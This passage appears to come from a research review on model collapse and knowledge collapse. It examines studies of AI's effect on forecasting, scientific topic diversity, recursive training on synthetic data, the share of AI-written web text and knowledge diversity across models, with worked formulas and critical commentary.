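For Spiro's models, $v$ is about 0.16. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.65 if half the questions resolved as yes, and 0.77 if 30% did. These figures are rough, because Spiro does not report the share that resolved as yes and the models were not perfectly calibrated. But most of the reported correlation, and perhaps all of it, could arise between models that have nothing in common except the questions. A fairer test would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and those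 that resolved as no.

All three models did overestimate the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A correlation doesn't show this shared error because it subtracts each model's average error first.

Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the end of October 2022 and the start of February 2023, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, as expected when more news comes in. After Spiro allowed for the movement towards the truth, a gap of 10 percentage points between model and crowd was associated with a movement of only 0.23 points towards the model, which was not statistically different from zero.

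This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. With 179 questions, Spiro had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it was real, and estimates that the test needed about 500. A bigger problem is that Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, from models that did not exist in early 2023, so the human forecasters cannot have consulted them. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to AI, because their combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. People who know less about a subject than the model does might well copy it more.

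Spiro also compared the average errors of the crowd and the models across five topics. The two patterns were very similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, but not afterwards. Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from people. That is plausible, but five topics are very few, chance could easily have produced the change, and the crowd's and models' errors are again calculated from many of the same outcomes.

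### Knowledge collapse

People could also grow more alike by learning from the same narrow source. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community whose members can either draw on the full range of human knowledge or pay less for an AI's version, which mainly covers the middle of that range. In the default simulation, a 20% discount on the AI version left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. The Decoder explains that the damage builds up over generations because each generation judges what there is to know by what the previous one preserved.

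To see how quickly this could happen, suppose knowledge follows a normal distribution and everyone relies on an AI that leaves out anything more than one standard deviation from the mean. The first generation keeps 68% of the original knowledge. If the second generation treats that 68% as all there is, and its AI applies the same rule to what is left, 41% of the original survives.

The process resembles model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose rare cases. But people, unlike models, can look for what their source leaves out. In Peterson's model, the community avoids collapse if enough people see that rare knowledge is worth the effort of finding it without AI.

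The figure of 2.3 comes from a simulation, so it depends on Peterson's assumptions. One assumption is that AI gives people the middle of the distribution. Models tend to do this when asked for a single answer, but much less when asked for several different ones. Another is that AI makes only common knowledge easier to get. If it also translates an obscure paper or finds a forgotten one, it makes rare knowledge easier to get too, and people might use more of it.

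*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a later paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, models how much knowledge people produce. Its example is a doctor whose work on a difficult case helps the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. If AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient still benefits but the profession learns nothing. The AI's advice eventually gets worse, because it depends on the same stock of knowledge. Here too, collapse is only one possible outcome, and it is unlikely if curiosity, professional standards or formal duties keep people working on hard cases.

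Centralised deployment would make either kind of collapse harder to escape. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that when a few language models distribute most knowledge, the institutions that run them decide what gets passed on, much as the mass media once did.

### Whether research is narrowing

Science is a good place to look for knowledge collapse, because researchers publish what they study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

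To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a vector. They repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 from the same field that didn't, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. That distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which the team interprets as many researchers working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

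The abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but this figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, not science before and after AI. Any set of papers that share a method will probably cover less ground than a set that doesn't. Papers that use telescopes cover fewer topics than physics as a whole, but that doesn't mean telescopes narrowed physics. AI papers make science narrower only if they replace more varied work that researchers would otherwise have done. They were also just 0.75% of the total, so two papers chosen at random would both use AI about once in 18,000 tries.

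It is also hard to show that AI causes the career benefits, since ambitious, well-funded scientists may take it up sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data is older machine learning, such as image recognition, and their method misses scientists who use a chatbot without mentioning it. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) likewise reports that AI-based papers from 2004 to 2024 concentrated on fewer topics than other papers, but it is again hard to tell whether AI was the cause.

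*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the words and technical terms of two randomly chosen papers in a field overlapped, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It looked at all the papers year by year, which avoids the problem of comparing two different sets. In physics and mathematics, variety barely changed. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began long before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Biology and medicine at first appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, but much of that came from journals adding standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. Most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 terms found in such passages.

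Two random papers share very few terms, so this measure could miss narrowing within a small specialism. It also covers only about three years since ChatGPT's release, and a project begun in 2023 may not have been published by 2025. Still, if AI had already narrowed whole sciences substantially, these figures should show some sign of it.

In one case, AI appears to have broadened research. AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out through slow and expensive experiments. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was unknown before then with those whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the second, so scientists moved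 towards proteins that few people had studied.

Researchers were all using predictions from one model, AlphaFold2, which makes it a highly centralised research tool. The result also fits Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists use AI mostly where data is plentiful. AlphaFold2 supplied data on proteins that had none, and researchers turned to those proteins. But Hill and Stein found no increase yet in early-stage work on medicines that target them.

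## How training on model output degrades a model

A model trained only on another model's output has no other source of information, unlike the people in Peterson's simulation. If that output never mentions a rare disease, the new model can't learn about it, and neither can any model trained only on the new model's output.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a developer trains a model on real data, uses it to generate a new dataset, trains the next model on that dataset, and so on. If every model matched its training data perfectly and generated unlimited text, nothing would change between generations.

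Three kinds of error build up. The main one comes from finite datasets, which can miss rare cases by chance. The second is that a model may be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults together will peak at a height that few people have. On its own, this error happens only once, because a second bell curve fitted to the first one's output can match it exactly. The third is that the training procedure may fail to find the best fit, even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match it.

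Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish early collapse, in which the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original data, from late collapse, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to that data and often vary very little.

### How a rare item disappears

Suppose one sentence in a dataset of a million mentions a rare disease, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If the model writes a million new sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is $(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 37%. If none does, the next model, trained on those sentences, would give the disease a probability of zero, and no later model could bring it back.

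An item with more copies in the original data lasts longer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how much longer. For a rare item with $c$ copies in a large dataset, the chance that it has vanished after $k$ generations is approximately

$$e^{-c\,g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}.$$

| Copies in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 | Lost after 100 |
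|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

The time an item takes to disappear is roughly proportional to its number of copies. If the loop runs long enough, only one item remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. An item that starts with a 1% share therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only thing the model produces. Its share averaged over many separate runs stays at 1% throughout, even though the item eventually disappears in nearly all of them.

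Real language models do not copy the frequencies in their training data exactly. They give some probability to sentences missing from that data, so they could occasionally produce a lost item again, and they can also introduce new errors.

### How the variance shrinks

The variance of a normal distribution behaves in much the same way. Suppose each generation draws $M$ values from the previous generation's distribution and uses them to estimate a new mean and variance. With the standard estimate, which is correct on average, the variance changes from $\sigma_k^2$ to

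$$\sigma_{k+1}^2=\sigma_k^2\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}.$$

Here $\chi^2_{M-1}$ is a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $M-1$. Each generation therefore multiplies the variance by a random factor with mean 1.

Repeated multiplication by such a factor still drives the variance towards zero. To see why, take a simpler factor that is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. Its average is 1, but one multiplication by each leaves only 75% of the starting value. Over many generations, what counts is the average logarithm of the factor, which is negative:

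$$E\left[\ln\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}\right]\approx-\frac{1}{M-1}.$$

After $k$ generations, the typical variance is about $e^{-k/(M-1)}$ times the original. With $M=100$, that is 36% after 100 generations and under 1% after 500.

The tails of the distribution disappear first. When the variance has fallen to 36% of its original value, the standard deviation has fallen to 60%. If the mean has not moved, 90% of the output now lies within one original standard deviation of it, up from 68%, so most of the output looks ordinary. But values more than three original standard deviations from the mean, which used to turn up once in 370 draws, now turn up less than once in a million.

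The mean also drifts, because each generation estimates it with a slight error. A model in late collapse therefore produces nearly the same value every time, and that value usually differs from the original mean.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated 10,000 such chains of models with $M=100$ and a known mean. The variance had fallen to 5% of the original or less in about 10% of the chains after 100 generations, and in over 70% after 500. But in at least one chain it had grown more than 10,000-fold. A few chains like that make the average squared error grow very large even while the variance in a typical chain shrinks towards zero. Xu and colleagues argue that the typical result matters more, because a developer trains only one chain of models.

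A hundred samples is very few. The typical variance halves after about $0.69M$ generations, where $M$ is the number of samples per generation, so with a million samples it would take about 690,000 generations. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow if datasets are large and training is close to optimal. Large datasets protect rare items less, because an item's survival depends on how many copies of it there are, not on the size of the dataset.

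Extra data also gives little protection if the procedure favours common outputs. Suppose a model describes time as a river in 90% of cases and as a thief in 10%, and its developer generates training data at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and then rescales them. The thief's share falls to 1.2% in the first generated dataset and 0.015% in the second, however much text the model generates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists low temperature among the settings that remove rare events from the next training set. Diffusion models turn random noise into images or other data step by step, and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a single approximation in these models, called truncation, is enough to cause a steady drift away from the real data.

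### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on test text from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

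When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. These models still predicted the test text better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. (Those runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real data may not account for the whole difference.)

Over successive generations, more of the generated text became highly predictable to the first model, as expected when the tails disappear. But some of it was so strange that the first model would hardly ever have written it, because each generation learned from the errors of the one before. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued, somewhat confusedly, about church architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with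 tails of various colours. The researchers tried penalising repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

The experiment's prompts always came from the original text, which probably slowed the models' decline. But the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare wording by design. This probably sped up the decline, so some of the damage may come from how the models generated text rather than from how little they generated.

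### Keeping the old data

In these experiments, most or all of the old data disappeared at each step. On the web, new text joins what is already there. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements in experiments, then explained the results with linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. In the regression, each generation has $T$ examples with $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the next generation learns from outputs that the current model produces, with fresh noise added. If each new dataset replaces the last, the test error after $n$ generations is

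$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

If the datasets accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The $i$th dataset makes up only $1/i$ of the pool when it is added, so its noise moves the fitted model $1/i$ as far as the first dataset's noise did, and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. These contributions shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds 1.645 times the first one, however many generations follow.

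Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third arrangement. In it, each generation replaces all earlier data with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic datasets | Accumulate |
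|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Larger synthetic datasets slow the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the datasets keep growing fast enough from one generation to the next. Xu and colleagues show that for unbiased estimates, dataset size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations. If it doubles each generation, for example, the squared error in estimating a mean never exceeds twice the first model's. But after twenty doublings, each generation would need about a million times as much data as the first. If the estimates are biased in a consistent direction, the datasets may have to grow faster than the square of the number of generations.

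Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the test error with each generation, while accumulating it kept the error steady or lowered it. When they replaced the data, the error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1, as one would expect if low temperatures remove rare text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" data, so the experiment tested whether later models could preserve the distribution of that model-written text.

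Accumulation was less effective for a model that generated faces. The model's error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define model collapse in their theory as error that grows without limit, though some others use the term more broadly. Under the narrower definition, a model can lose part of its tails without collapsing.

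### How much real data is enough

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula assumes that no real data arrives after the first generation. People do keep writing, but their text is mixed with model output, often without labels. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out when a model can learn the true distribution from such a mixture. In their analysis, the real data follows a normal distribution in several dimensions, and the model estimates its mean and covariance from everything collected so far, without knowing which samples are real.

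Let $r_t$ be the real share of the new data in round $t$, $n_t$ the amount of new data, and $N_{t+1}$ the total after adding it. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

Each term is the newly added real data as a share of the whole pool. If every round adds the same amount of data, the terms are roughly proportional to $r_t/t$. Any fixed real share then satisfies the condition, even one in a thousand, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of $1/\ln t$ satisfies the condition, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ falls too fast. After 10,000 rounds, these shares would be about 11% and 1%.

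When the condition fails, the estimates level off some distance from the truth. Even with no new real data, the squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice that of the first model, which is much milder than the collapse that replacement causes.

However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. If less than half of the new data is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. If 90% is synthetic, it takes 32 times as much, and if 99% is, about $10^{15}$ times as much. In a pool of a million samples where 90% to 95% of each batch is synthetic, removing the synthetic samples would improve the estimate as much as a thousandfold increase in useful data.

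Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated pictures. The generator improved on its starting quality whenever some of the new pictures were real, though more slowly as the synthetic share rose. With a large synthetic share, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may explain this.

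*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for a model that chooses among $n$ possible outputs. Earlier work had calculated how much human data would keep such a model close to a stable balance between human and synthetic data, measuring closeness by the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. That distance can be misleading when there are many outputs. If one distribution is spread evenly over half of 10,000 outputs and another over the other half, they share no outputs, yet the distance between them is only 0.02.

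Marchi and colleagues use a distance that does not shrink in this way. In one case they work out, the required ratio of human to synthetic data grows faster than $n^{2.5}$, where $n$ is the number of possible outputs. In the earlier analysis it grows in proportion to $n$. Ten times as many possible outputs would therefore require a ratio more than 300 times as large, instead of ten times.

This doesn't contradict Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, because Marchi and colleagues allow for persistent training errors and changes in temperature, which Turgeman and Tirer's model doesn't include. The ratio from Marchi and colleagues also guarantees stability, but less human data might be enough.

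### When models train on one another

Most of this theory covers a single chain of models, but developers also train on the output of other developers' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these relationships as a network, with an arrow from each data source to every model that learns from it. By their definition, a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data.

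Wu and colleagues call a source stable if it never changes, like a supply of real data or a model that is no longer retrained. They call a model an unstable source if it keeps being retrained and no stable source supplies it with data, directly or through other models. They prove that, under certain conditions, the models that collapse are exactly the unstable sources and any models that learn from them, directly or through others. The conditions include that datasets do not grow too quickly and that each source supplies at least some minimum share of the training data of every model that learns directly from it.

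A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing. If model A learns from real data and model B learns only from A, neither collapses, because real data keeps correcting A. If models C, D and E learn only from one another, all three collapse, and so does a model F that takes 90% of its data from the real world and 10% from E. F's estimates contain a tenth of E's error, which adds a hundredth of E's squared error to F's. If E's squared error grows by one unit every generation, it will add ten units to F's after 1,000 generations, and the amount will keep growing.

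If one more model in a network starts training on another's output, the outcome can change for the whole network. In one example, several models learn from one another and from a model that never retrains, and none of them collapses. If the fixed model then starts retraining on the output of one of the others, it stops being a stable source, and every model in the network collapses.

These results describe what happens after unlimited rounds of training, so they give little indication of how soon anyone would notice a collapse. The condition for being an unstable source is also strict. If even a small fixed share of fresh real data reached C in every round, it would pass through C to D and E, and none of the models would collapse.

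### Checking output before reusing it

A developer can also check a model's output before training on it. Suppose the model writes a program $c$ with probability $p(c)$, and the check accepts it with probability $r(c)$. Its share of the next training set is then

$$q(c)=\frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,r(c')}.$$

If 40% of a model's programs are correct, and a test accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones, about 86% of the accepted programs will be correct. The test adds information the model did not have. A reviewer who accepts 60% of correct and incorrect programs alike leaves the proportion at 40%, so the next model trains on the same mixture as it would have without review.

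*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that in linear regression, a model repeatedly trained on synthetic data avoids collapse if a suitable outside verifier filters the data. Without filtering, its error keeps growing. The filtered data moves the model towards the verifier's knowledge, so it would presumably pick up the verifier's mistakes too. However, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a carefully checked subset of synthetic data was better for training than the full human-written dataset.

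Problems can arise when a model checks its own output. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code-writing models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, each on its own programs for five rounds. In some runs they kept every program. In others they applied a fixed outside check, keeping either programs that compiled or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. In the rest, the model reviewed its own programs, either by rating each one good or bad or by picking those most predictable to it. The table gives each model's success rate on one set of programming problems, using the outside check and the form of self-review that worked best for that model.

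| Model | Before | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model performed much worse at the end than at the start. Self-review did best for three of the four models, but on a second set of problems, the runs without review did best for two models.

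Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stable training needs outside verification. They prove that if a model gives the same acceptance score to everything it is likely to write, self-review has no effect on the training data. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while their correctness fell. They also prove that AI review works nearly as well as a fixed outside standard if its decisions stay close enough to that standard. For example, if the standard accepts at least half of the programs for every task, and the AI's chance of accepting a program never differs from the standard's by more than five percentage points, the training sets they produce differ by at most 10%.

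The scores are weaker evidence for their conclusion than the theorems are. Self-review kept the best quarter of 20,000 programs, while the outside checks stopped as soon as 5,000 had passed, so self-review was much more selective. The outside checks were also undemanding, because none tested whether a program did what the task required. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%, but programs that ran could still give wrong answers.

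## Whether model collapse is happening, and whether more models would prevent it

In experiments on model collapse, researchers decide how much AI-generated text each new model trains on. For models that companies release, the amount depends on how much of this text is on the web and what developers do with it.

### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the training text for language models. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

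Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag needs correcting. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}},$$

where sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector catches. The main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text, so nearly all of those were false positives. On English text known to come from AI, it caught about 72%. If it flags 27% of pages, the true share is therefore about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which estimates separate false-positive rates for different kinds of page and allows for uncertainty in all the rates.

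The correction is least secure for languages other than English. The detector caught only 36% of AI texts in a test that covered few of these languages and used models from around 2023. It had very few false positives, so the correction nearly triples the share flagged. If the detector actually catches 50%, the estimate for pages with no English would fall from 17% to about 12%. A second detector checked the English pages, but the team's model suggests it was hardly better than chance, so the English figures depend almost entirely on the first detector. The growth rates also assume that the first detector's accuracy stayed constant after 2021. If it detects newer models' writing more easily, some of the acceleration isn't real.

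Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, finding signs of substantial AI writing or editing on one in ten pages in July 2026. Pew ran the same detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots and did not correct for errors. The table also includes Pew's figures by type of site, taken from The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026).

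| Pages | Visokay and colleagues | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.8% (English only) | 10% |
| No English | 17.0% | – |
| .com | 29.5% | about 10% |
| .edu | 6.1% | about 1% |
| .gov | 5.8% | about 1% |
| Most linked sites | 11.6% | – |
| Least linked sites | 27.5% | – |

Missed AI text cannot explain the gap, because even if Pew's detector caught only 72% of AI pages and never flagged a human one, the corrected share would be only 14%. More likely, Pew required stronger signs of AI before counting a page. Pages that AI only lightly edited matter less for model collapse anyway, because they still contain what their human authors knew.

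Both studies find much more AI text on commercial sites than on government or university ones. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important those linking sites are. The highest-ranked group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, has less AI text than the lowest-ranked group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. The gap hardly changed when the researchers allowed for language, length and type of site. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text than a random sample of the web contains.

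The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happned* (2026) reports a count by the company Graphite, in which AI's share of newly published articles reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50% since about January 2025. AI's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new articles stays level, because new pages contain more AI text than the old ones, which people mostly wrote. That alone would make growth in the overall share slow down, but Visokay and colleagues find that it sped up. This may be because site owners are using AI to revise old pages, or because AI is still spreading among pages that aren't articles, such as those of shops and small businesses.

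In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, synthetic data hardly slows learning until it makes up more than half of the new data. The synthetic share of new articles is close to half, but their model is simple and may not apply to language models.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether this much AI text causes model collapse depends partly on what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They then forecast what would happen to leading models trained on web text, but not separately for every definition.

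| What "collapse" means | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | No |
| Error on real data rises at all | – |
| Error on real data grows without limit | No |
| Outputs lose almost all their variety | – |
| Extra training data brings different gains than before | Possible |
| Whole types of content vanish or blur together | Yes, but extent and speed unclear |
| Rare content vanishes | Yes, but extent and speed unclear |
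| Models produce things unlike any real data | – |

Researchers define model collapse in so many ways that they can disagree about whether the same graph shows it. One team repeatedly trained a face generator on a growing mixture of real and generated pictures. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

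Schaeffer and colleagues gave most weight to studies that resemble how developers work, and less to those that discard the old data after each round. Developers have used more data for each new model. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. Filtering has also improved, and the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text. The weighting is a judgement, and Schaeffer also co-wrote Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper, which supplies some of the main evidence that accumulating data prevents the worst outcomes.

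They also estimate how long total collapse would take in the simplest theory, where each model exactly copies the frequencies in its training data. The expected number of generations is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of how varied the data is. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed any effect.

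But total collapse means only one item is left, and in the same theory rare items disappear much sooner, however large the dataset. Keeping the old data prevents outright loss, but a rare item still becomes a smaller share of the dataset. Ten copies among a trillion tokens become ten among ten trillion if none of the added text mentions the item. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that research on accumulating data had dealt only with average error, so the effect of accumulation on rare content remained an open question.

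### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) mentions one project that rewrote two trillion tokens of web text, and several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

To find out what works, they had small language models rewrite web pages in various formats. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch, each on 21 billion tokens, and averaged each model's scores across 12 standard tests. Models trained only on the original pages scored 11.82, and those trained on DCLM, the best collection of ordinary web text they tried, scored 13.77.

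| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture beat DCLM. Even models trained only on rewritten text did better than those trained on the original pages, though only the maths version clearly beat DCLM. In a further test, mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat DCLM, and the best had 60% to 80%. Rewriting could also make poor pages useful, as good pages mixed with rewritten poor ones scored 12.99, more than the good pages alone.

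The variety of the rewritten texts mattered more than how closely they followed instructions. When a Qwen model rewrote pages as maths problems, it followed the instructions every time in a sample of 1,000, but in a larger sample 76% of its texts began with the same word, "Problem:". Another model, SmolLM2, produced a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its texts were far more varied, and models trained on them performed better.

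These results show that a large amount of synthetic text need not harm a model, but they do not come from a closed loop, because the rewriting model always worked from a real page and the researchers trained only one generation. The tests may also overstate the benefit of the rewritten text. With tables, the score on one reading test rose by 18.7 points, perhaps partly because the rewritten pages resembled its questions, while the score on a common-sense test fell from 9.25 to 7.66. All the tests were in English, and none was designed to measure rare knowledge.

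### Whether rare knowledge is disappearing

The models behind the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 almost certainly learned from a web that already contained a good deal of AI text. Catastrophic collapse has not happened, but a model can improve overall while losing rare knowledge. Suppose 1% of questions are about obscure subjects, and accuracy on these falls from 60% to 30% while accuracy on the rest rises from 80% to 85%. The overall score still rises, from 79.8% to 84.5%. Progress also doesn't rule out harm from AI text, because more computing power and better training methods could have outweighed it.

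Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of knowledge in successive models more directly. They asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. If a share $p_i$ of a model's claims on a topic falls into group $i$, its diversity score is

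$$D=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that spreads its claims evenly over 1,000 groups scores 1,000. If it makes some claims much more often than others, it scores lower.

Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, whereas model collapse would have lowered it. The largest jumps were in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. But GPT-5, the most diverse model, still had an average diversity score of only 2,621, compared with at least 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search. Letting models consult web pages before answering raised their scores. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues think this may be because larger models memorise more.

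The scores count false claims as well as true ones, so a model that made up more facts would look more diverse, even though it would be collapsing by one of the eight definitions. Newer models may also give longer answers, which leave more room for lesser-known facts. Most importantly, Wright and colleagues chose only topics with reasonably developed English Wikipedia articles. This excludes the most obscure knowledge, where losses should appear first.

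Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about country-specific topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English article significantly more in five of eight countries, and the local article significantly more in none. However, the researchers asked all the questions in English. They also combined the results from all the models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

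Small languages could be especially vulnerable, because a few thousand machine-written pages might outnumber everything people have published in one of them. The 17% estimate for non-English pages can't show whether this is happening, because it averages over all languages other than English. For more than half of those pages, Visokay and colleagues had no labelled texts in the same language to test the detector on. A better test would be to ask each new version of a model the same questions about local history and dialect words, in the language concerned, and have speakers check the answers.

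### One model or sixteen

If rare knowledge is at risk, more models might help preserve it, because one model could supply what another has lost. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They used OPT-125m, the small model from Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model of about the same size.

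Hodel and West divided a fixed set of 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a model, and trained each copy on its own share. Each copy then wrote continuations of its share, block by block, as in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the copies' output, then divided it equally among them as training data for the next round. They did this for ten rounds, each time measuring the copies' average perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

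A single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Sixteen models started worst and improved over the rounds. One model had the best average over the first three rounds for OPT and the first two for GPT-2, but four models had the best average over all ten. When Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

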